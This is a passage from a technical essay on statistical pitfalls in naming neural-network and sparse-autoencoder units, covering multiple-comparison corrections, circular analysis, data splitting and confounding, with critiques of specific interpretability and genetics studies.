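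*Simultaneous inference* (2008) shows that separate analyses with a false discovery rate of q also have a rate of q when combined. This doesn't contradict the previous point, because the paper defines the rate as the expected proportion of false rejections among all rejections a rule makes. For a meaningless unit this proportion is 100%, so no rule that ever rejects can reduce it to 5%. Separate corrections are safer for large groups with many real associations each, such as network layers with thousands of units. Grouping by concept also does less harm in the example, because there are only 50 concepts. If ten of them had no matching unit, separate corrections would falsely match at most 0.5 of these concepts to a unit on average.

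Pooling all 50,000 p-values and applying Benjamini–Hochberg once works in the example if each aligned unit has one real concept, since only about five of the 105 rejected pairs are false. If each has ten, because the list includes related labels such as "duck", "bird" and "animal", the 1,000 real pairs raise the p-value limit to about 1 in 1,000, and about 52 false pairs pass as well. Only 5% of the rejected pairs are false, but they are scattered over the meaningless units, while the real pairs are concentrated on 100 units. About 46 meaningless units get a name, so 32% of the named units are meaningless, nearly the same as with separate corrections.

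Huang, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Power, false discovery rate and Winner’s Curse in eQTL studies*, found the same effect in simulations of how genetic variants influence gene activity. They tested each of 618 genes, 200 of which were each regulated by one variant, against all the variants near it. Nearby variants are strongly correlated, so one regulated gene could have over 1,000 significant variants. With pooled Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%, more than 60% of the genes reported as regulated were false discoveries in some scenarios with 2,000 or more people. Larger samples made this worse because they added more significant variants to the regulated genes. Even pooled Benjamini–Yekutieli exceeded 5% in some large samples.

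Both genetics studies recommend hierarchical corrections. In the version by Peterson and colleagues, applied here to units and concepts, the analyst first calculates one p-value per unit to test the null hypothesis that the unit is associated with none of the concepts. To do this with the Simes formula, the analyst sorts the unit's p-values for the individual concepts from smallest to largest, multiplies the one at rank k by the number of concepts divided by k, and takes the smallest result. For the ten p-values in the table above, the result is 10 × 0.001/1 = 0.01.

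The analyst then applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the 1,000 unit p-values, which in the example selects about 105 units, five of them meaningless. Finally, the analyst applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the concepts within each selected unit, with the level multiplied by the share of units selected, which here gives 0.05 × 105/1,000, or about 0.005. This adjustment corrects for having selected the units with the same data. The procedure limits both the share of named units that are meaningless and the average share of false names within named units.

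Peterson and colleagues use a table of 40 tests, covering eight traits for each of five genetic variants, to show how much these error measures can differ. Two of the ten rejections (20%) are false. Three variants have at least one rejection, but one of them has no real association, so 33% of the variant discoveries are false. The share of a variant's rejections that are false averages 23% over all five variants and 39% over the three discovered ones.

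They also simulated 3,000 variants and 100 traits, with real associations for only 60 variants, each with 25 traits. Pooled and separate corrections both met their own targets, but only the hierarchical correction controlled the share of discovered variants that were false. Separate corrections can be expected to let through about 5% of the 2,940 unrelated variants, or 147, which is more than twice the number of real ones. Huang and colleagues also found that hierarchical methods controlled errors much better, except when statistical power was low. A Bonferroni correction within each gene, followed by Benjamini–Hochberg across genes, kept the false discovery rate well below 5% and found about as many regulated genes as most of the more elaborate combinations.

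Peterson and colleagues' guarantee on the false share within selected families requires either independence between families or a form of positive dependence among all the p-values. Units tested on the same items are not independent, and positive dependence can't be assumed without checking, so Bonferroni within units is a sensible choice for the unit p-values. *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (2017) extends hierarchical testing to more than two levels. An analyst could use it to test layers, then units, then concepts, with error control at the levels they plan to report.

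### Tables that can never reach the limit

With 50,000 tests, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most one in a million. The smallest p-value the earlier 20-image table can produce is 0.0007, so a duck unit could not pass on those images even with a perfect match. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the unit could pass only if the procedure rejected at least 723 hypotheses in all.

More data helps only if the unit is active often enough. If a unit is active on n of N items, and the concept is present on K items with K at least n, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is C(K, n)/C(N, n), as *Identifying statistically significant combinatorial markers for survival analysis* explains. For 1,000 images, 50 of them with ducks, this gives:

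| Images on which the unit is active | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

A unit active on four images or fewer cannot pass the Bonferroni threshold for any concept this common, so it cannot produce a false rejection and the correction does not need to count it. In 1990 R. E. Tarone turned this observation into a method. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) describes it as a search for a number k. For each candidate k, the analyst counts the tests that could reach a p-value of α/k or less. The smallest k that is at least as large as this count replaces the total number of tests in Bonferroni's formula.

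Suppose each of the 50 concepts is present on 50 of the 1,000 images, 800 units are active on at most four images, and the other 200 are active on between five and 100. The 800 rarely active units can never be significant at a limit of 5 in a million, which leaves 200 × 50 = 10,000 tests. Since 0.05/10,000 is 5 in a million, this is Tarone's limit, five times Bonferroni's limit of 1 in a million. A unit active on six images, five of which show a duck, has a p-value of 1.5 in a million, which is significant under Tarone's limit but not under Bonferroni's.

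The method limits the family-wise error rate however the tests depend on one another, by the same argument as Bonferroni. The analyst must use only the margins to decide which tests to exclude, because excluding tests after looking at the overlaps would bias the result. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) notes that many methods for finding combinations of properties use Tarone's idea because they have to test enormous numbers of rare combinations. Tarone's idea can also speed up the Westfall–Young method. In *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015), the program stops searching a shuffled data set when no remaining test could produce a p-value below the smallest one already found.

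Benjamini–Hochberg also wastes power on such tables, because it assumes that a true null hypothesis produces a p-value of t or less with probability t. For Fisher's test the probability is often lower, and it is zero when t is below the smallest p-value that the margins allow. In 2011 J. F. Heyse proposed replacing t by the average of the true probabilities over all the tests,

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₘ(t))/m,

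where Fᵢ(t) is the probability that test i has a p-value of at most t if its null hypothesis is true. The analyst can calculate every Fᵢ from the margins. Since F̄(t) is usually smaller than t, more p-values pass.

Heyse's procedure does not always keep the false discovery rate below the chosen level. Döhler, Durand and Roquain (2017), in *Improving the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure for Discrete Tests*, corrected this by dividing each Fᵢ(t) by a number slightly below 1, and proved that the corrected versions control the rate if the tests are independent. They expect this result to hold under realistic dependence between tests, as it seems to for Benjamini–Hochberg, but have not proved this. Their theory also covers mid-p values, which do not satisfy the usual conditions for Benjamini–Hochberg. The software package *DiscreteFDR* (2019) controls the false discovery rate for discrete tests.

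The gain depends on the data. Heller and Gur (2011), in *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests*, had looked for drugs associated with reported side effects. Döhler and colleagues tested 2,446 drugs for an association with amnesia, using one Fisher's test per drug. They found 24 significant drugs with ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg and 27 with their own procedures. In a simulation with 25 people in each group, neither kind of procedure had useful power to distinguish an event rate of 10% from one of 25%. If all tests have the same margins, Heyse's average gives no gain. In an enrichment analysis, the number of top genes is the same for every unit, so any gain must come from differences in pathway size.

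### Corrections in interpretability research

Other searches in interpretability also need a correction for multiple comparisons. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) divided the neurons of image classifiers into clusters and tested whether these were more specialised than random groups. They compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, combined the clusters' ranks into one p-value per network, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% across the experimental conditions. A single cluster can at best rank first out of 20, which gives a p-value of 0.05, far too weak to survive a correction over many clusters. Combining the ranks avoids that problem, but a significant result then applies to the clustering method and does not identify which clusters are specialised.

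In *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, Janik and Sankaran (2022) searched for meaningful directions in a latent space without concept labels. They trained a small network with 20 hidden units to classify 2,000 points in a square by whether they lay in a central disc, above it or below it. They then drew 500 random directions in the latent space and measured how strongly moving along each one changed the predicted class probabilities. They scored each direction by the standard deviation of this sensitivity over all the points.

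The researchers first considered Benjamini–Hochberg, but it would have required a separate randomization test for each direction, and some p-values came out as exactly zero. They instead used the local false discovery rate, which is the estimated probability that a result with a given score is null. This method assumes that most directions are null, fits a distribution to the bulk of the scores, and flags directions whose scores lie far outside it. For the upper and lower classes, the flagged directions mostly corresponded to vertical movement in the square, which is what separates those classes. For the disc, they pointed many different ways.

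This is a reasonable check when the answer is known. However, the null distribution comes from typical directions, which may well affect the classes too, so a flagged direction is unusually influential compared with those. The 500 scores are also highly dependent on one another, because the sensitivity to any direction is a weighted sum of the sensitivities to the 20 hidden units. Janik and Sankaran present the method as a way to explore candidates and leave the user to work out what a direction means.

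#### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder units

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used model-X knockoffs to find units related to sentiment. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a unit. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other units as the originals do, but the analyst creates them without looking at the labels, so they contain no extra information about the labels. A unit that helps predict the label should do better than its copy, while one that doesn't (a null unit) is equally likely to do better or worse.

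Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through the language model Pythia-70M and kept the 512 most active units from a sparse autoencoder with 32,768. A regression then predicted whether each review was positive from the 512 units and their 512 copies, with a penalty that pushed many weights to zero. The score W of a unit is the absolute weight of the original minus that of the copy. For a target false discovery rate q, the procedure selects all units with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest value for which

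(1 + number of units with W ≤ −t) / (number of units with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

The number of units on the negative side estimates the number of false discoveries on the positive side. With q = 0.1, the procedure selected 129 units at t = 0.158, so at most 11 units had a score of −0.158 or less.

This approach handles correlated units well in theory, but its null hypothesis differs from that of Fisher's test. It tests whether a unit adds information about sentiment once all the other units are known, whereas Fisher's test treats each unit on its own. A unit that duplicates another could therefore pass Fisher's test easily and still add nothing. The procedure also covers only one concept at a time, so running it for 50 concepts would again require deciding which tests to correct together.

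The guarantee requires copies with the right joint distribution, but Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution fitted to the units. Sparse-autoencoder activations are often exactly zero, and a normal distribution almost never produces a zero. A null unit and its copy are therefore not interchangeable, so the 10% rate is approximate, with an error of unknown size. Enkhbayar mentions the normal approximation in the abstract but later claims that the method does not require normality.

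Some of the conclusions go too far. Enkhbayar infers that about 75% of the 512 units carry no real signal, but failing to select a unit does not show that it is null. The paper also describes units with strongly negative scores as misleading, although null units should produce negative scores as often as positive ones. The selected units' scores were 5.4 times the typical magnitude of the others, but a large gap is unsurprising because the units were selected by score.

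#### "Grandmother cells" in a model for tables

A "grandmother cell" is a neuron that responds only to a single concept, such as one's grandmother. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looks for such neurons in TabPFN, a network trained to make predictions from tables of data. The network has 12 layers of 192 neurons, or 2,304 in total. The data came from patients arriving at emergency departments, and the concepts were diagnostic codes. The four prediction tasks included whether the patient would need intensive care.

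For each concept, Knauer and Rodner ranked the neurons by their mutual information with it. A neuron's surprisal for the concept is −log(r), where r is the share of neurons that rank at least as high. Its selectivity is that surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the concepts, so a perfect grandmother cell would have a selectivity of 1. If the mutual-information scores are independent and identically distributed across neurons, the p-value for a surprisal is r. If the surprisals are also independent and identically distributed across concepts, the p-value for a selectivity s is (1 − s)^(C − 1), where C is the number of concepts. They multiplied the smaller p-value by 2 × 2,304 × C, a Bonferroni correction for two tests on every pair of one of the 2,304 neurons and a concept. The correction also covers their search for the best pair in each task.

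| Task | Concept | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The best pair was significant in two of the four tasks, and would remain so after a further correction for the four tasks. But the ranking itself could never have been significant, because the top-ranked neuron has r = 1/2,304, which the correction raises to 2C, and 2C is always above 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the result.

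The most significant pair, a neuron matched with congenital malformations, is significant largely because the neuron is so weakly associated with every other concept. The pair's surprisal of 6.13 means that the neuron ranked only fifth for congenital malformations. Dividing 6.13 by the selectivity of 0.73 gives a total surprisal of 8.4, which leaves about 2.3 for all the other concepts together. The published p-value implies that there were about 20 concepts, so the others averaged about 0.12, compared with the 1 expected under the null hypothesis. A surprisal of 0.12 corresponds to ranking below almost nine tenths of the neurons.

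That pattern could arise even if no neuron were selective for congenital malformations. Suppose some neurons carry little information about any diagnosis, and one code is so rare that its mutual-information scores are mostly noise. Those neurons will rank low for the common codes but roughly at random for the rare one, and with 2,304 neurons, a few are likely to rank near the top for it. The formula assumes identical distributions, which excludes consistently uninformative neurons, so it would make such a result look far less likely than it is. Knauer and Rodner list scarce data, dependence between layers and the hierarchy of diagnostic codes among the factors their test does not account for. They describe the selectivity they found as moderate and conclude that none of the neurons was a true grandmother cell.

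## Choosing a name and testing it on the same data

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the analyst counts every test that could have supplied the reported result. Much of the search for a name happens before anyone writes down a p-value, so the analyst can report far fewer tests than the number of chances they had to find an association.

### Searches that nobody counts

Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 1,000 images, and an analyst compares it with 50 concepts, each present in 100 of the images. If the concepts are unrelated to the unit and to one another, the expected overlap with each is 10 images, but the largest of the 50 overlaps is typically 17. An overlap of 17 has a one-sided p-value of 0.015. An analyst who picks the best match by eye and runs Fisher's test only on that concept will therefore usually report a significant result. Bonferroni's correction for 50 tests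 would raise the p-value to 0.76.

Tuning the activation threshold has a smaller effect, because different thresholds give overlapping sets of active items. In a large data set, an analyst who tries the top 5%, 10% and 20% of activations and keeps the smallest p-value has about an 11% chance of getting one below 0.05 for an unrelated concept. Searching through layers or training runs can produce more false positives. If ten training runs give ten unrelated candidates for a duck unit, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is up to 40%.

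Rewording the concept after looking at the images is the hardest kind of search to count. In the earlier table of 20 images, five of the six images that activate the unit show a duck, and the p-value is 0.018. Suppose the sixth shows the only goose in the table. If the analyst changes the name to "waterfowl", all six active images have the concept and the p-value falls to 0.0022. The new name may well be better, but the analyst chose it because of the goose, and would have chosen another if the sixth image had shown a boat. Nobody can count the names the analyst might have chosen, so there is no number to put into Bonferroni's formula.

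Brain researchers have the same problem. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* uses the term "vibration of the effect" for how sensitive a result is to arbitrary analysis choices. It notes that researchers may alternate between looking at the data and testing them for months, until they lose track of which came first. In *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020) discuss a practice similar to threshold tuning, in which researchers fit the time window of an analysis to landmarks in the recordings. They have a good reason to do this, because effects can occur at different times in different experiments. An analyst naming units has a similar reason to adjust the threshold, and can do so safely by looking only at the activations, not the labels.

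### Why the winning odds ratio shrinks

Selecting the concept with the largest overlap also exaggerates the strength of the association. In the example with 50 unrelated concepts, that overlap is 17, which gives an odds ratio of 2.0. On 1,000 new images, the expected overlap with the same concept is 10, which gives an odds ratio of 1.

Real associations also tend to look weaker on new data. Suppose one of the 50 concepts has a true odds ratio of 2, so that its overlap with the unit is usually about 17. Under Bonferroni's correction, the p-value must be at most 0.001, which requires an overlap of at least 21. An overlap of 21 gives an odds ratio of 2.8, so every sample that passes overstates the true value. About 15% of samples pass, and their average odds ratio is 3.1. An analyst who repeats the study on new images should expect an odds ratio of about 2, and will often find that the result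 is no longer significant.

This is called the winner's curse, and it is worst for associations that only just pass. If the true odds ratio were 5, about 99% of samples would pass, and those that did would hardly overstate it. A stricter correction reduces the number of false names but makes the exaggeration worse, because a weak association then passes only in samples that overstate it more.

### Circular analysis

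*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines circular analysis as using the same data first to characterise the variables and then to test them. Its example is a group of neurons whose average firing rate doesn't change after a manipulation. The researchers divide the neurons by their activity before the manipulation and find that the less active ones fire more afterwards. Noise alone can produce this pattern, since a neuron that happened to be quiet at the first measurement will tend to be more active at the second.

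Naming becomes circular when the analyst has already used the labels to choose the unit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a duck, and 1,000 units that have nothing to do with ducks are each active on 100 of the images. The smallest p-value among those units will typically be about 0.001. Training a network on the labels is a more thorough search of the same kind, because it adjusts every weight to fit them. A large enough network can memorise even random labels, so a unit may match the label "duck" closely on the training images and not at all on others. Fisher's test on the training images would then show only how well the network fitted its labels.

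Labels can also depend on the same measurements as the unit. Biologists often assign cell types by clustering cells on their gene counts, which are also the autoencoder's input. A random excess in one gene's count can then both activate the unit and move the cell into a particular cluster. *Reducing double-dipping in single-cell topic models with three-way count splitting* (2026) describes a version of this problem in which an encoder calculates how strongly each cell expresses a "topic", and a researcher then tests whether some gene is more active in cells with a high value. That gene's count is one of the encoder's inputs, so part of the association comes from the calculation itself, even when the test uses held-out counts. The proposed remedy is to calculate the topic without the tested gene. The dependence is a problem if the name is meant to describe the cells' biology, but not if it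 means only that the unit responds to the gene.

### Splitting the data and what it costs

The simplest protection is to choose the name on one part of the data and test it on the rest. The second part does not influence the name, so the analyst can try any number of concepts, thresholds and wordings on the first part and still need only one test per unit. The odds ratio in the second part is also free of the winner's curse, as long as the analyst reports it whether or not it is significant. Related items, such as tokens from one document, need to stay in the same part.

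Splitting the data lowers power. If the analyst had the concept with a true odds ratio of 2 in mind from the start, Fisher's test at the 5% level would detect the association 65% of the time with all 1,000 images and 48% of the time with 500. Splitting compares better if the analyst has to search through the 50 concepts. The right concept has the largest overlap in the first half about 29% of the time, and the second half confirms it 48% of the time, so the chance of both is 14%. Bonferroni's correction on all the images finds it 15% of the time. In this example, splitting therefore has almost as much power as correcting for all 50 tests, and it also accounts for analysis choices that can't be counted. The analyst can make one part larger to favour either finding the concept or confirming it. For rare units and concepts, though, either part may contain too few cases to reveal an association.

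### Clusters found and tested on the same data

Splitting does not work for every kind of circular analysis. Suppose a measurement follows one normal distribution across 100 cells, and an algorithm divides the cells into a high and a low cluster at the mean. The cluster means will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, and an ordinary t-test will give a t of about 13, although there is only one population. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) gives a similar example where hierarchical clustering splits a single normal distribution into two groups. Genes may then appear to distinguish two cell types that do not exist. *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (2024) traces these false positives to data with no clusters or unclear ones.

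Clustering half the cells and testing the other half doesn't avoid this problem, because the researcher still has to assign the second half to clusters using those cells' own measurements. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) gives each new observation the cluster of its nearest neighbours in the first half. High values go to the high cluster again, and the test still rejects the null hypothesis far too often. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) reaches the same conclusion. Splitting does work for naming units on human-labelled images, because the label on a new image doesn't depend on the unit's activation.

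Selective inference uses all the data for both clustering and testing. It calculates how often chance would produce a difference as large as the observed one, counting only data sets in which the algorithm would have found the same clusters. Large differences are common in such data sets even when there is only one population, so the observed difference has to be larger to count as evidence than it would if the two groups had been fixed in advance. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the method from whole profiles to single features, such as one gene. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to the procedure but still reuses the clustering data in the test instead of relying on held-out data alone.

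Most of these tests assume normally distributed data, but gene counts are not normally distributed. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022) simulated 1,000 data sets of 200 cells and ten genes, with every count drawn from the same Poisson distribution. It then took logarithms of the counts and divided the cells into two clusters. Selective inference did better than the naive test but still rejected too often. Count splitting kept the error rate at its nominal level. It randomly divides the molecules counted in each cell, rather than the cells, into two sets, which are independent if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The researcher clusters the cells on one set and tests them on the other, so every cell already has a cluster when the test begins.

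### Concept induction: new images for each label

A series of studies from Kansas State University separates proposing a name from confirming it. The studies use concept induction, a logic-based search for a description that fits one set of examples and excludes another. The first, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, examined 64 neurons of an image classifier. For each neuron, it collected one set of images that activated the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum and another set that activated it to at most 20%. It then searched a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia for concepts that distinguished the two sets.

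The search ranks concepts by coverage, the share of images in the two sets that a concept classifies correctly. A useless concept can score highly. With 10 strongly activating images and 590 others, a concept absent from all 600 would score 0.98. The confirmation step is therefore essential. The researchers searched Google Images for each label and ran 80% of the results through the network. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of these images activated the neuron, a cut-off they call "somewhat arbitrary". They then used the remaining 20% for a Mann–Whitney test against images retrieved for other labels, and 19 of 20 labelled neurons passed at the 5% level.

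Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with another network and another scene dataset, SUN2012. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the Mann–Whitney test at the 5% level. They report no correction for multiple comparisons, but one would change little. The same 26 would pass with Bonferroni's correction for either 32 tests or all 64 neurons, and all 29 would pass with Benjamini–Hochberg.

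The activity on other images is a bigger weakness, and the confirmation rule ignores it. These are some of the confirmed neurons:

| Label | Target images that activate the neuron | Other images that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 81% | 23% |
| Dishwasher | 96% | 25% |
| Snowy mountain | 95% | 53% |
| Fence | 99% | 78% |

If snowy mountains appeared in 1% of images, the third neuron would have a precision of about 1.8%. The fence neuron is active so often that an unrelated label would have more than a one-in-three chance of reaching 80% on 80 images. The Mann–Whitney test does show that both neurons respond more strongly to their own labels, and a higher activation threshold would probably improve their precision.

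*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measured this activity on other images at four thresholds. A neuron labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a road) was active on 85% of images retrieved for other labels. That share fell to 20% when counting only activations above 40% of the neuron's maximum, and to 3% above 60%. Combining neurons also reduced activity on other images. A single skyscraper neuron was active on 99% of skyscraper images and 55% of others, while three neurons were active together on 95% and 29%.

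Dalal and colleagues call the share of non-target images that activate a neuron its "error margin", and interpret it as the probability that a detection is wrong. But this share is the false positive rate, and the probability that a detection is wrong also depends on how common the target is. For the neuron labelled "buffet", the error margin is 12.4% at a threshold of 20% of the maximum activation. At most 84% of buffet images could exceed that threshold, since only 84% activate the neuron at all. Even if all of those did, about 94% of detections would be wrong if 1% of images showed a buffet.

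They then compared the margins from Google with those from a second collection, ADE20K, for which paid workers had added missing labels. They tested 33 concepts at four thresholds, or 132 hypotheses, each at the 5% level. In 72 cases, activity on non-target images was significantly lower in ADE20K, which they took as confirming the margin. A further test on these 72 cases together gave a p-value of 0.0000006, but this test is circular because they had selected the cases for showing a decrease. Cases selected this way would seem to show a consistent decrease even if the two collections did not differ. Some of the other margins were far too low for ADE20K. At a threshold of 40%, the crosswalk neuron's margin was 1.5% on Google's images, but 9.8% of the ADE20K images without a crosswalk activated the neuron.

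### Generating hypotheses with sparse autoencoders

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use named units to find what predicts an outcome, such as how often people click on a headline. They train a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole text. A regression with a penalty on the weights then selects the 20 units that best predict the outcome. For each unit, a language model reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and proposes a concept that separates them. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the concept with the highest F1 on 200 further texts.

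All of this selection happens before the test. Another language model then marks which held-out texts contain each concept, and a regression tests whether the 20 concepts predict the outcome. Across three data sets, 45 of 60 concepts were significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 20 concepts in each set. The best of three rival methods produced 24. Because the test uses new texts, Movva and colleagues don't have to correct for the units and wordings they rejected. To preserve power, they set aside 4,400 headline pairs for testing and used 8,800 for training.

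The final test compares the concept with the outcome and doesn't involve the unit, so a name that describes its unit poorly could still pass. Movva and colleagues prove that a concept predicts an outcome about as well as its unit does if the two coincide closely enough, but the guarantee is weak in practice. Their names had an average F1 of 0.84. For a name with that score, the theorem allows a gap of at least 16 percentage points between the difference in click rate associated with the concept and the difference associated with the unit. Of the 15 significant concepts for headlines, 14 were associated with differences of 16 points or less. Without the held-out test, the fit between name and unit would therefore be little evidence of whether the concept predicts the outcome.

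### Glyph: names for units in clinical data

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to abdominal CT scans, the radiologists' reports on them and laboratory results. They obtained 4,285 units from the data of 14,652 patients at one hospital and tested each unit for an association with 141 diseases diagnosed one to four years later. After a Bonferroni correction for all 604,185 unit-disease pairs, 4,463 associations remained significant, involving 397 units.

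The researchers had chosen the 141 diseases from 1,278 candidates, mainly because the underlying models predicted them best at the same hospital. If the same patients contributed to both steps, the correction should have covered all the candidates, which would make the significance threshold nine times stricter. Patients who had no part in the selection provide stronger evidence. Of the 4,463 associations, 69% were significant again in other patients at the hospital, and 74% at a second site with more patients. At a third site, where the researchers could not test the laboratory units, 55% of the rest were significant. The odds ratio between a unit named "cirrhotic liver morphology and varices" and later liver cancer was 2.45 at first and 2.55 in new patients at the same hospital. The first p-value was about 10⁻³⁹, so the winner's curse could have inflated the first estimate only slightly.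 The odds ratio was lower at the other two sites, at 1.73 and 1.64, more likely because of differences between hospitals.

Holland and colleagues named only units already associated with a disease. A language model read 20 cases that activated the unit strongly and 20 that did not, and described the difference in one sentence. To test the description, the model received 20 new cases of each kind in random order, was told that exactly half belonged to the unit, and sorted them. A unit counted as interpretable if the model sorted at least 75% correctly. At the original hospital, 88.6% of the units from radiology reports were interpretable, and 76.6% and 86.7% of interpretations "generalized" to the two external sites. It is unclear from the wording whether the last two figures include names that had failed at the first hospital. Of the units from the scans themselves, 52.5% were interpretable.

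The rule is good at excluding uninformative names, since a model that guessed would pass only once or twice in 1,000 attempts. It is less good at measuring how well a name fits. With 40 cases, a name whose true accuracy is 70% has about a 31% chance of passing, and one whose true accuracy is 80% has a 16% chance of failing. The task is also easier than real use, because half the cases activate the unit strongly and weakly activating cases are left out. If a unit is strongly active in 2% of patients, and the model correctly classifies 75% of those patients and 75% of the rest, only about 6% of the patients it judges to fit the name would activate the unit strongly.

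A unit that fails the test may still be meaningful, because the model judged the scan units from the written reports, which can omit findings visible on the scans. One unit was associated with later sepsis, but the model could not name it. Radiologists who looked at the scans that activated this unit found severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel, which the reports did not consistently mention. Their description is based on those scans, so it still needs to be tested on scans they have not seen.

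## Associations produced by a third variable

Correcting for multiple comparisons and testing names on held-out data both protect against chance associations, whose odds ratios move towards 1 as the analyst adds images. A false association produced by a confounder, a third variable associated with both the unit and the concept, passes both checks because the confounder makes the two occur together in every sample from the same source. Adding images makes this association more significant.

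Interpretability researchers use "spurious correlation" for both chance associations and confounding. Enkhbayar uses it for chance associations that appear when someone tests thousands of units. In the Spurious Correlation Removal benchmark, which *Aligned Training* (2026) describes, it means confounding. A classifier learns to predict a concept such as profession from sparse-autoencoder units, using training data in which profession is correlated with gender. Researchers then set the units that encode gender to zero and measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced data.

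### A water unit named "duck"

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, 200 show water and 800 show land. One unit is active on 90% of the water images and 5% of the land images, whether or not there is a duck. Ducks appear in 40% of the water images and 2.5% of the land images.

| Images | Unit and duck | Unit only | Duck only | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 72 | 108 | 8 | 12 | 1.0 |
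| Land | 1 | 39 | 19 | 741 | 1.0 |
| All | 73 | 147 | 27 | 753 | 13.8 |

Among the water images, the unit is active equally often with and without ducks, and the same is true among the land images. In the pooled table, however, 73 images have both a duck and an active unit, compared with an expected 22. Fisher's one-sided p-value is about 10⁻³⁰, which would pass a Bonferroni correction for any realistic number of tests. With ten times as many images in the same proportions, the odds ratio would still be 13.8, but z would rise from 13 to 41. An analyst who chose the name using half the images would confirm it on the other half.

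The unit's odds ratio with water is 171, and its F1 is 0.86 for "water" compared with 0.46 for "duck". An analyst with labels for both would therefore correctly name the unit "water". If nobody has labelled water, "duck" may well be the best name on the list, and the analyst would then choose it by mistake.

Pooling can even reverse an association, an effect called Simpson's paradox. If ducks hid some of the water, the overlap might be 70 instead of 72 in the water images and 0 instead of 1 in the land images. With the same margins, the odds ratios would be 0.64 and 0, so in both kinds of image the unit would be active less often when a duck is present. The pooled odds ratio would still be 11.7.

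### Testing within strata

If the analyst has labels for the confounder, the remedy is to divide the items into strata, which are groups that share the same value of the confounder, and compare only items within the same stratum. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel method combines the results. With a, b, c and d again standing for both, unit only, concept only and neither, and N for the size of a stratum, its estimate of the common odds ratio is

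Σ(ad/N) / Σ(bc/N),

where each sum runs over the strata. For the water unit, this is

(72 × 12/200 + 1 × 741/800) / (108 × 8/200 + 39 × 19/800) = 5.25/5.25 = 1.

By contrast, a unit active on 90% of duck images and 5% of all others, whether or not the images contain water, would have an odds ratio of 171 both before and after stratifying by water.

The accompanying test compares the total overlap with the sum of the overlaps expected within the strata. Here both are 73. An exact version extends Fisher's test by fixing the margins of each stratum, so that the overlap in each has a hypergeometric distribution. It multiplies the strata's probabilities for each way of dividing a total overlap t between them, then adds these products to get the probability of t. For the water unit, the probability of a total of 73 or more is 0.59, so the association with ducks has disappeared.

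A computer can approximate the same p-value by shuffling the duck labels among the water images and, separately, among the land images. Shuffling token labels within each document likewise removes the effect of anything its tokens all share, such as the document's topic. With several confounders, the analyst can instead use a logistic regression with a separate constant for each stratum.

All these methods test for an association in a consistent direction across strata. If the unit were positively associated with ducks on water but negatively associated with them on land, the two associations could cancel out, so the analyst should also look at each stratum's table.

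### Concepts and words that occur together

The most obvious confounders are other concepts. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a neuron in an image classifier whose most strongly activating images suggested two descriptions, one of small round whiskers and one of a curly, dense coat. They then generated new images for each description. The neuron's activation rate, a measure of how consistently it responded, was 0.26 for the whiskers and 0.98 for the coat. Both features were common in the original images, but apparently only the coat caused the neuron to activate.

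Correlated concepts can also affect what a unit learns. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and controlled how often particular values occurred together, such as positive sentiment and science. They trained sparse autoencoders on language-model activations for these sentences, then found the unit that correlated best with each concept. With one autoencoder design, the average of these correlations was stable until the correlation between the concepts reached about 0.5, then fell. With another, trained on differences between pairs of sentences, the average remained stable even when the concepts had a correlation of 1. Mueller and colleagues conclude that with the right design, confounding may matter only when the correlation is nearly complete. However, a unit that follows only sentiment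 could still be named "science" if the labelled data contain the same correlation and no sentiment labels.

In text, a word's position and frequency can confound associations. A unit active on the first ten tokens of every text would be associated with greetings, and a unit active on rare words would be associated with chemical names. Suitable strata for such cases are groups of tokens with similar positions or word frequencies.

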